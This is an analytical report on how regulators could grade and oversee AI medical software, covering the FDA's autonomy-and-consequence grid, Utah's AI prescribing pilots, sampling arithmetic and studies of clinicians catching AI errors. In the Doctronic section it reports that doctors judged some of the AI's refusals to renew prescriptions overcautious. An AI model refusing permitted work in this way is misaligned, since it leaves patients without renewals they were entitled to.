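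It is less clear which axis should account for a user's inability to check an output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes with the two components of risk in ISO 14971. The activity axis corresponds to the probability of harm, because more autonomy means less oversight, and the consequences axis corresponds to severity. On that reading, a patient's inability to check an output should move a function along the activity axis, because it makes an insulin overdose more likely but no more severe. Yet Innolitics reports that patient-facing functions may move up the consequences axis, and Crowell & Moring reports the same for measurement and signal-processing functions, whose outputs users often cannot verify. A function already at the "severe" end of the consequences axis cannot move any higher, so an adjustment on that axis would add no protection for patients in the cases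 where an unnoticed error is most dangerous.

The FDA describes its discussion paper as neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether existing law would allow these approaches. The paper also discusses tests modelled on doctors' training and a larger role for monitoring after sale. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later.

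There are also few products to test the grid on. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 and which uses a language model for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. The two sources may be counting differently, because Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

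### What commenters made of the grid

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the commenters included patients, providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, calls the two-axis structure "a meaningful conceptual advance" in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). But it argues that neither makers nor FDA reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. It accepts that a disclaimer does not make an output less directive, and points out that this doesn't establish what would. It wants objective criteria and worked examples from several fields of medicine.

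The Chamber believes these criteria should cover errors in both directions, an approach the FDA is also considering. A tool that fails to send a sick person to hospital delays care, while one that sends too many people there causes anxiety and unnecessary treatment, and users may stop trusting it.

The Chamber also fears that small differences in how a maker describes a device could lead to very different burdens, and that companies would then design around the boundaries instead of the risk. This is a fair criticism of any grid whose cells trigger all-or-nothing duties. The military grid limits the problem by adding work in stages. If a company's product moves from "influential" to "redundant fault-tolerant" in the catastrophic column, the company must analyse the design as well as the requirements and architecture, but it stays under the same legal regime.

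The Chamber would not presume that tools for patients carry a higher risk. It would look at how a tool's output leads to clinical action, including how urgent the matter is and whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. A tool that collects questions for a patient's next appointment differs from one that tells the patient to change a dose today. The Chamber's members would benefit if the FDA dropped the presumption, but the distinction is sound, and a regulator could also apply it to tools for professionals.

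The Chamber would use the grid to decide how much evidence and monitoring a device needs, but opposes using it to determine the device's class or route to market. Covington finds that the FDA has not yet made clear how the grid relates to classes I to III or how much evidence each region would require. The firm adds that the grid doesn't help developers work out whether their software is a device.

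Medical groups have a different stake, because their members would supervise the products graded "supervised." *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, because they say developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. If so, a regulator should hesitate to treat a product as much safer because a doctor is in charge. The AMA has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI, which is compatible with almost any grid of autonomy and consequence.

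### The same software with and without a doctor

British hospitals use DERM, a tool from the British company Skin Analytics, for patients with suspected skin cancer. It analyses magnified photographs of skin lesions and separates possible cancers from benign lesions. In one arrangement, a dermatologist also checks the lesions that DERM classifies as benign. In the other, those patients can leave the cancer pathway without this check.

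Britain placed DERM in class IIa, and that class covered both arrangements. In the EU, DERM obtained class III certification for autonomous use in 2025. It would be tempting to attribute the higher class to autonomy, but British device law still follows an older EU directive, and Rule 11 of the newer EU law does not mention autonomy. Read literally, it would put DERM in class III even if a dermatologist looked again, since a missed melanoma can kill. (COCIR's count of three class III software products in the EU database does not include DERM, perhaps because registration was still voluntary when COCIR counted.)

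Removing the dermatologist changes how much the company needs to prove. Suppose a hospital will accept sending home at most 1% of patients with melanoma. If the DERM software works alone, its miss rate must be below 1%. By a standard rule of thumb, a study that finds no misses among *n* cases shows with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*, so the company would need roughly 300 melanomas without a miss. If a dermatologist would catch half of DERM's misses, the software could miss 2%, and 150 melanomas without a miss would be enough, but someone would also have to show that the dermatologist catches half of those misses.

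In 2025, Britain's health technology assessor, NICE, recommended that hospitals use DERM for three years while they collect more evidence, including evidence on people with black or brown skin.

Two FDA decisions from spring 2018 allow a comparison under US law, though for different conditions. OsteoDetect helps doctors find wrist fractures on X-rays. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and tells clinic staff either to refer the patient to a specialist or to repeat the test in a year, without a doctor interpreting the image. The FDA put both devices in class II.

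The evidence for the two products differed much more than their class. OsteoDetect's maker tested the software on 1,000 existing X-rays and had 24 clinicians read 200 cases. IDx-DR's maker ran a prospective study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites and set minimum results in advance. IDx-DR correctly identified about 87% of patients with more than mild damage and about 90% of those without. The FDA therefore received evidence closer to real use for the autonomous product without moving it to a higher class. That seems reasonable for a disease that usually progresses slowly, since a repeat test in a year offers another chance to find it.

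### Four versions of the sepsis software

The four versions of the hypothetical sepsis software differ only in autonomy, so they are useful for comparing the scales. The model isn't generative, so the FDA's paper would not cover it, but the logic of the grid applies equally well. The table gives one reasonable placement of each version on each scale. The number in the last column is the military index for an accident that could kill.

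| Version | AMA category | FDA activity axis | Military standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score that staff look up | Augmentative | Informational, non-directive | Influential: 3 |
| Warning that interrupts | Augmentative or autonomous level I | Informational, action-directing | Semi-autonomous: 1 |
| Order for a doctor to sign | Autonomous level I | Action-taking, supervised | Semi-autonomous: 1 |
| Order sent to the pharmacy | Autonomous level II or III | Action-taking, fully autonomous | Autonomous or semi-autonomous: 1 |

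The AMA and FDA scales rise steadily from one version to the next, whereas the military index reaches its strictest level as soon as staff have to act on a warning. If staff still depend on the software to notice the patient, that part of its job remains at index 1, even though a signed order might seem to warrant index 2 because a doctor must complete it.

The military placement shows more clearly than the other two scales that greater autonomy makes false alarms more harmful but has little effect on the harm from missed cases, unless it also makes staff less watchful. Suppose that in one month the software wrongly flags 100 patients and misses 20 who have sepsis. If doctors refuse to sign 80 of the 100 unnecessary orders, 20 patients receive antibiotics they do not need. If the software sends the orders itself, all 100 do. The number of missed cases is 20 either way, because the software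 produces no order for a patient it has not flagged. Greater autonomy may also get antibiotics sooner to the patients it correctly flags.

A regulator who graded the sepsis software mainly by autonomy would therefore be strict about unnecessary antibiotics and lenient about missed infections, which are more likely to kill. The consequences axis has to correct this imbalance. All four versions belong near its "severe" end, so even the score that staff look up would sit in the top left corner of the FDA's grid. The FDA has not specified what it would require of software in that corner, and any protection for patients depends on those requirements.

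### What a place on the grid leaves out

Software that only sorts a queue is hard to grade. Suppose a radiologist has 60 brain scans to read at eight minutes each, or eight hours in total. In random order, a patient with a bleed in the brain waits about four hours on average. A tool that moves six suspicious scans to the front delays every other patient by at most 48 minutes. A tool that ranks the whole list could miss a bleed and put that scan among the last six, so the patient would wait more than seven hours.

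A tool that moves a few urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's list and a tool that ranks the whole list both reorder it without asking anyone, which is an autonomous action with consequences for the patient at the bottom. A company could still call both tools informational and non-directive, because neither recommends a treatment and a radiologist eventually reads every scan. Their classification depends on whether the regulator considers the software to be deciding the diagnosis or the waiting time. A grid of autonomy and consequence can handle this if the regulator first lists everything the software does, including changing who gets seen and when, and then places each function separately. Ranking the whole list should be placed in a stricter category than flagging urgent cases, even if the same model does both.

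The grid doesn't account for how often a tool is used, so a tool can cause more total harm than one placed much higher on the grid. Suppose people consult a skin-rash app ten million times a year and 2% of its answers are wrong. If users act on 90% of the wrong answers, and one in 10,000 of those cases ends in serious harm, the app causes 18 serious injuries. Suppose also that hospitals use an autonomous stroke tool 5,000 times, with the same error rate. If staff stop half of the errors, and one in five of the rest causes serious harm, the tool causes ten serious injuries.

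Rating risk per use still makes sense, because the app's benefits also grow with the number of users, and a stroke patient cares about the danger of the treatment, not how rarely hospitals give it. Aviation sets its limits per flight hour for much the same reason. But a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, or how soon to investigate a small rise in errors, should care about totals, which a product's place on the grid doesn't show.

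The activity axis is also a proxy for how often supervisors catch errors, which nobody has measured. Lenz's reading, in which harm becomes more likely as oversight decreases, holds only if the oversight works. If supervisors stop only 10% of wrong orders, 90% still get through, yet the product has the same "supervised" place on the grid as one whose supervisors stop 90%. It might even be more dangerous than a fully autonomous product, if its maker relied on the doctor's signature and left out the automatic dose limits that an autonomous product would have needed. The military standard is more careful because its third row requires several independent safeguards against each hazardous condition as well as a person's approval.

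## The view that approval should be lighter and supervision in use stronger

When a regulator approves a product, nobody knows how often it will make errors on real patients or how many of those errors the supervising doctors will stop. Both only become clear in use. Supporters of this view would therefore ask for less evidence before sale and watch the product much more closely afterwards.

They point out that a premarket study tests one version of a product on one group of patients, often with better equipment and more attentive staff than an ordinary clinic has. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) followed a Google system that had done very well on stored photographs of the retina. In Thai clinics, nurses often had to take photographs in poor light, and the system rejected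 about a fifth of the images as unreadable. The clinics then had to refer those patients to a specialist elsewhere. More tests on stored photographs would not have revealed the problem, but a few weeks' trial in one clinic probably would have. The case therefore supports testing in real conditions more than it supports selling first and testing later.

Innolitics, a consultancy, argues that a premarket study captures performance at only one point in time, and that paying for it before earning anything can bankrupt a company. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody could have predicted, and Innolitics expects any serious manufacturer to do it anyway. Innolitics sells help with both kinds of evidence, so its preference for monitoring is not obviously self-serving, but lighter premarket requirements would save its clients money before launch.

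### What waiting costs

Delay can also harm patients, though nobody can identify which ones. In the earlier sepsis example, staff and software together recognised 900 of 1,000 patients in time, against 700 for staff alone. Suppose a region has 1,000 such patients a month and another study would take a year. If the software works that well, waiting means 2,400 fewer patients are recognised in time.

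But the software might do harm in practice. Suppose staff come to rely on it so heavily that together they recognise only 500 patients a month in time, 200 fewer than before. If nobody notices for a year, 2,400 patients lose out, and launching at once is better on average only if the chance of harm is below 50%. If monitoring reveals the problem and hospitals switch the software off within two months, 400 patients lose out, and launching at once is better on average if the chance of harm is below about 86%.

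Few people would accept odds close to that, because in medicine, causing harm counts for more than delaying help. Still, the calculation shows that the lighter approval proposed in the fifth view is a reasonable trade only if the promised supervision happens and someone detects failures quickly and can act on them.

The best-known evidence on the burden of approval comes from EU rules for medical devices in general. According to MedTech Dive, the European Commission's 2025 evaluation of these rules traces them to concerns about safety and insufficient data under the previous framework, which dated from the 1990s. The new rules took effect for most devices in 2021, and there was early concern that too few notified bodies existed to carry out the assessments. By October 2025 there were 51. Lawmakers had extended the transition period to 2027 or 2028, depending on a device's risk class. Surveys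 of notified bodies for the Commission had found that certification commonly took 13 to 18 months.

In its reform proposal, the Commission acknowledges that makers also discontinued certain devices for small groups of patients because the cost of moving to the new rules made assessment uneconomic. The Commission expects the reform to save about €3.3 billion a year.

These figures show that assessment is slow and expensive, but they don't measure how much patients' health suffered as a result. The savings are a forecast by the institution that wants the reform. The discontinued devices were already on the market, so their makers could often cite years of experience with patients, which a company with new AI software can't do. The evidence therefore makes a better case for exempting established devices from a second full assessment than for giving new AI software a lighter first one.

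### Licensing AI as doctors are licensed

Some researchers would oversee AI much as medical students are overseen. Students aren't tested on every patient they might meet, but they pass exams and treat patients under supervision before working alone. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a licensing framework along these lines in *JAMA* in 2026, and the FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI cites their work. According to the agency's summary of two recent papers of this kind, reported by Eglovitch, the papers found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules and proposed licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

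The FDA's own version, which it calls a competency-based approach, starts with benchmarking, meaning large-scale tests away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements that the tests might cover:

- Safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the product's scope, and showing uncertainty when it is warranted.
- Clinical skill: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, and communication.
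- Reliability: giving consistent answers when a question is repeated or reworded, and working equally well for different groups of patients.
- Agentic skill, for products that carry out several steps themselves: planning safely, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible.

A product would also lose marks for being too cautious, for example by refusing questions it should answer. The company would have to test the finished product as hospitals will use it, not just the general-purpose model underneath. Public test questions may also be in a model's training data, in which case a high score on them is weak evidence that the model performs well.

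Five kinds of clinical confirmation could follow. They are in rising order of rigour and patient exposure, and a product's place on the two-axis grid would decide how far up the list it had to go. The table shows what each step would mean for the sepsis software:

| Step | What happens | For the sepsis software |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The product processes past patients' data | It scores last year's records |
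| Shadow deployment | It runs on current patients, but staff don't see its output | It scores tonight's patients in the background |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | Little use here, but suited to a chatbot |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases | Doctors decide whether each score was right |
| Prospective study | Staff use it under a plan fixed in advance | Researchers compare wards with and without it |

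Shadow deployment measures errors on real patients without exposing them to those errors. But it can't measure the catch rate, because users don't see the warnings and so can't follow or reject them. For an assistive function, only the last step tests the function and its user together, and the FDA suggests that not every product would need that step.

The discussion paper then asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. The company might rerun the original benchmarks at intervals, and independent clinicians might review samples of real outputs. Someone would also watch for drift, a change in performance as patients or medical practice change. The same benchmarks could be used to retest a modified product, perhaps under a change plan the FDA had approved in advance. The agency already runs a similar pilot, TEMPO, which according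 to MedTech Dive exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use.

The comparison with doctors only partly works. A regulator can give software the same exam ten thousand times, or every night, which it could not do with a doctor. But examiners trust a medical exam partly because they know what kind of person passes it. A doctor who can manage a difficult case of heart failure will almost certainly notice that a patient has stopped breathing, whereas software may do well on hard questions and fail an easy one. A flaw in a widely used model can also affect a thousand hospitals at once, while a bad doctor harms patients at one practice.

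### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone furthest in applying the model. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend certain state rules for a company and collect data on what happens. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the system compares the photo with prescription records from a national network. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid painkiller.

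Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, loosens supervision in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after it is made. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

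The list of about 190 drugs includes vitamins and allergy tablets, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which controls the heart's rhythm. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner can cause severe bleeding, and a patient who runs out of one can have a stroke, so both kinds of mistake matter, as they do with sepsis warnings.

Doctronic's main evidence beforehand was a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations. Its AI chose the same top diagnosis as the doctor in 81% of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. These results are encouraging, but the study tested a different task. Diagnosing a sore throat requires different information from deciding whether a patient's kidneys still tolerate a drug taken for years.

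#### Results of the first five months

The state published early results in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor found the decision appropriate. The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases. Doctors agreed with 69% of these refusals and thought the rest were too cautious.

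Out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed about 72. The first doctor hesitated over six or seven of those, and in about two neither doctor was satisfied with the information the AI had gathered. Without supervision, those two renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy. They would not necessarily have hurt anyone, since a doctor may want another blood test for a patient who would have been fine without it.

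These figures warrant caution. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, and the report gives percentages without the number of cases behind them. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, though the state has since started an independent one. A second doctor looked only at cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second doctor might have judged some of the renewals that the first accepted to be less safe.

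About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Reviewers had rated the risk from disagreements between the AI and doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. The case for early access depends on those benefits, so it remains incomplete.

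The office also examined the pilot's design in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's ordinary health record, and compared this with how much doctors usually know when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient.

#### When may supervision loosen?

A licensing system needs a pass mark, but the agreement sets no minimum for any of the rates that Doctronic must report, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says only that the company must show "consistent safety" before the next phase can start. The state can therefore be as strict or as lenient as it likes. So far it has been slow to loosen the rules. Seven months after the launch, Doctronic still needed a doctor's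 approval for every renewal.

Press accounts of the phases also differ from the agreement. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of every decision. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the agreement counts 250 patients in total. The difference is large for a dangerous drug that is rarely renewed. The agreement's drug list puts medicines that prevent clots in their own class, so doctors would check 250 of these renewals before the AI could issue one alone if Becker's is right, but might check only a dozen under the agreement.

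### First prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a second pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatment to patients who have not had it before. Patients pay $4.99 a month and upload photographs of their face, which the AI analyses to recommend a topical treatment. They check in every week, and the company's clinicians take over if the treatment isn't working.

Supervision follows a similar pattern to the renewal pilot but loosens sooner, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes:

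| Supervision | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves every prescription in advance | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A doctor checks a sample | 5–10% a month | A weekly sample |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser as saying that the middle stage covers "approximately 500" further patients, so that stage would end at about the 600th patient.

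Nolla's AI has more freedom than Doctronic's because it starts treatment instead of continuing what a doctor began. But the wrong cream for mild acne usually causes only irritation or a few wasted weeks, so a shorter trial period seems reasonable. The adviser says the company also tested more than 10,000 cases in advance. He hopes to include patients as young as 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. The company is also exploring birth control. A safe record with acne creams would be weak evidence of safety in those uses.

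Nolla's contract also protects patients by barring the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Many software licences don't offer this protection.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose doctors check Nolla's first 100 patients and find no mistakes. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, the rule of thumb from the melanoma example. At that confidence level, 100 clean cases rule out an error rate above about 3%, and 500 rule out one above about 0.6%.

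That may be enough for common, mild errors. It is nowhere near enough for rare ones that kill:

| Cases checked | Highest error rate compatible with no errors | Chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases | Chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% | 1% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% | 2.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% | 12% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost 100% | 95% |

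If the renewal software made a fatal mistake once in 10,000 cases, doctors who checked all 1,250 patients in the first two phases would have an 88% chance of never seeing one. If the service then renewed a million prescriptions a year, it would cause about 100 deaths a year.

The evidence is weaker for particular groups of patients. If one patient in 20 takes a blood thinner, the first 250 patients will include about 12 who do. Finding no errors in those 12 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 22% for that group.

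The arithmetic also holds only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, a clean record in 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 6%. The product must also stay the same. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it overcautious. That might well help patients, but the cases doctors had already checked would then give the state weaker evidence about the software that later works on its own.

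Spot checks after the trial period have limits too. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and 1% are wrong. A 5% sample has about a 39% chance of including at least one of the ten errors, and a 10% sample has nearly a two-in-three chance. Over a year, either sample would probably reveal the problem, but by then about 120 patients would have received a wrong renewal.

There are alternatives to simple random sampling. A state could review every renewal of a dangerous drug and one in a hundred renewals of allergy tablets, or test the software on invented cases designed to provoke the worst errors. A random sample of the sepsis software's warnings would include no missed patients, so the hospital would do better to start with all the patients doctors eventually diagnosed with sepsis and check what the software had shown for each. Five hundred such patients would give a good estimate of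 how often the software misses sepsis, at least among cases that were eventually recognised.

### Recalls of AI devices

The United States has already tried lighter approval in a milder form, since most AI devices reach the market through FDA clearance, which often requires no clinical study. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker and colleagues (2025) found that only about 56% of 903 AI devices had a reported clinical performance study when authorised. For about 24%, the public summary stated that no such study had been done.

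*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined recalls among 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices were involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. The study also linked recalls to a lack of clinical validation before sale.

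This is a problem for supporters of lighter approval, because a decent clinical study could often have caught the kind of errors that surface within months. But the link between missing studies and recalls doesn't prove that one caused the other. Many devices of every kind lack a study, so we would expect some recalled devices to lack one too. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than nine in ten recalls, perhaps because their products have more users and so someone is more likely to notice a failure.

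An early recall can also mean that supervision worked. US regulators count many software corrections as recalls, so a company that looks for faults and fixes them quickly can have more recalls than one that never looks. Recall figures would be more informative if they showed how long each fault had existed and how many patients it had affected before anyone reported it.

### Can supervision bear the weight?

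Reporting is the weakest part of this approach. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied the FDA's main database of adverse events and concluded that the existing system was insufficient for judging whether AI devices are safe and effective. A nurse can see that a pump has broken, but when software gives too low a sepsis score, the patient appears to have died of sepsis and the staff may never suspect the software. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has the same weakness, because it requires the company to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware".

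MedTech Dive quotes a lawyer who expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates, and a medical ethicist, Kellie Owens, who welcomes the attention to monitoring but finds current standards too loose. In September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public which measures, data sources and warning signs to use when monitoring AI devices in practice, according to Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices*.

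Supporters can reply that they want active checks by independent reviewers, not more forms for busy nurses to fill in. That answers the criticism in principle, but it also means that lighter approval should wait until those checks exist. A company, by contrast, benefits from lighter approval as soon as it launches.

Critics also object that early patients become test subjects. In the Utah pilots, the first patients are the best protected, because a doctor approves each prescription. The risk is greater for patients who come just after the switch to later review. If Nolla's true error rate were 3%, which a clean record in the first 100 cases would not rule out, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription before a doctor looked at it. Patients in Utah know they are dealing with AI and can ask for a doctor instead, whereas a hospital patient whose nurse uses sepsis software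 usually has no such choice and may be too ill to make one.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately and complaining that the board had learned of it late. The state refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It has since set up a working group with the board, and board members helped develop the Nolla pilot. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

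The legal basis is uncertain as well. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own rules but cannot waive federal ones, so the pilots also depend on the FDA's apparent decision not to intervene, which a later administration could reverse. The FDA's authority over a licensing-style system is doubtful too, because US states license doctors while the agency regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's power over devices that can do a doctor's job.

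It is also unclear who is liable for mistakes. A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (2026) that courts had not worked out whether the company behind an AI would bear the same responsibility, mostly because nobody had yet asked them to. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

A new statute could settle some of this. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres build for their own use. The law would neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

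Hospital-built models are a promising place to try lighter approval. A hospital that writes its own sepsis software knows its patients, can see what happened to them, and can switch the software off the same day without having to persuade an outside company that something is wrong. But the software's reviewers may be colleagues of its developers, and one hospital may see too few cases to notice a rare error. The case for regulating these models separately is also weaker if the hospital shares its model with others, because it doesn't know their patients and can't read their records.

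## Do professionals catch the errors of the AI that assists them?

A hospital can switch off faulty sepsis software the same day only if somebody notices the fault, and the doctors and nurses who use it are best placed to notice it. The FDA's independent-review criterion, COCIR's matrix and the "supervised" positions on the autonomy scales also depend on professionals to catch errors. Doctors are often confident that they can. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee GPs in Germany, one trainee said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." But three of the trainees recalled cases in which an answer could easily have swayed them.

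Researchers can test this confidence by giving clinicians advice that contains known errors and counting how many get through.

### Two experiments from 2023

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

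| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column shows the catch rate. Even the very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the errors. But the radiologists never rated the same mammograms without a suggestion, so we don't know how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

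Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, December 2023) measured clinicians' accuracy both with and without AI. They showed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3.

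Explanations did not prevent the damage from biased AI, although they exposed the fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that highlighted features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician could have noticed this by looking at the highlighted area.

Clinicians did better in an older study of heart tracings. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, reports that they accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. This implies that they caught about 75% of the errors, perhaps because a trained doctor can reread a tracing in a minute. Even so, about 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

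### Wrong advice from language models

Newer experiments use language models, which can produce fluent arguments for wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

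In one trial, physicians offered error-free ChatGPT advice named the right main diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for physicians offered flawed advice in three of their six cases. If both groups did equally well with sound advice, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). Even that may overstate how well they reviewed the advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who never read the wrong advice. The trial had no group without AI.

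In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 questions each before seeing any advice. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%).

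That 65% leaves out the questions that both the physicians and CORA got wrong, so it is not the catch rate. In the published counts, physicians were wrong at first in 215 cases. CORA was right in 171 of these and wrong in the other 44. CORA gave 92 wrong outputs in total, including these 44. Physicians corrected 110 of their wrong first answers, all in cases where CORA was right.

| CORA's answer | Physicians correct before seeing it | Physicians correct afterwards |
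|---|---|---|
| Right (644 cases) | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong (92 cases) | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All (736 cases) | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

The physicians therefore caught about a third of CORA's errors. They deferred to CORA on some, but they lacked the knowledge to recognise many others, so more vigilance would not have helped with those.

A Spanish experiment suggests that doctors and AI tend to find the same cases hard. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran in every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it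 was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. Without a comparison group, researchers could therefore easily blame the AI for mistakes that doctors would have made alone. One author works for the company that makes the assistant, which is a reason for caution about the assistant's benefits, but hardly about this result.

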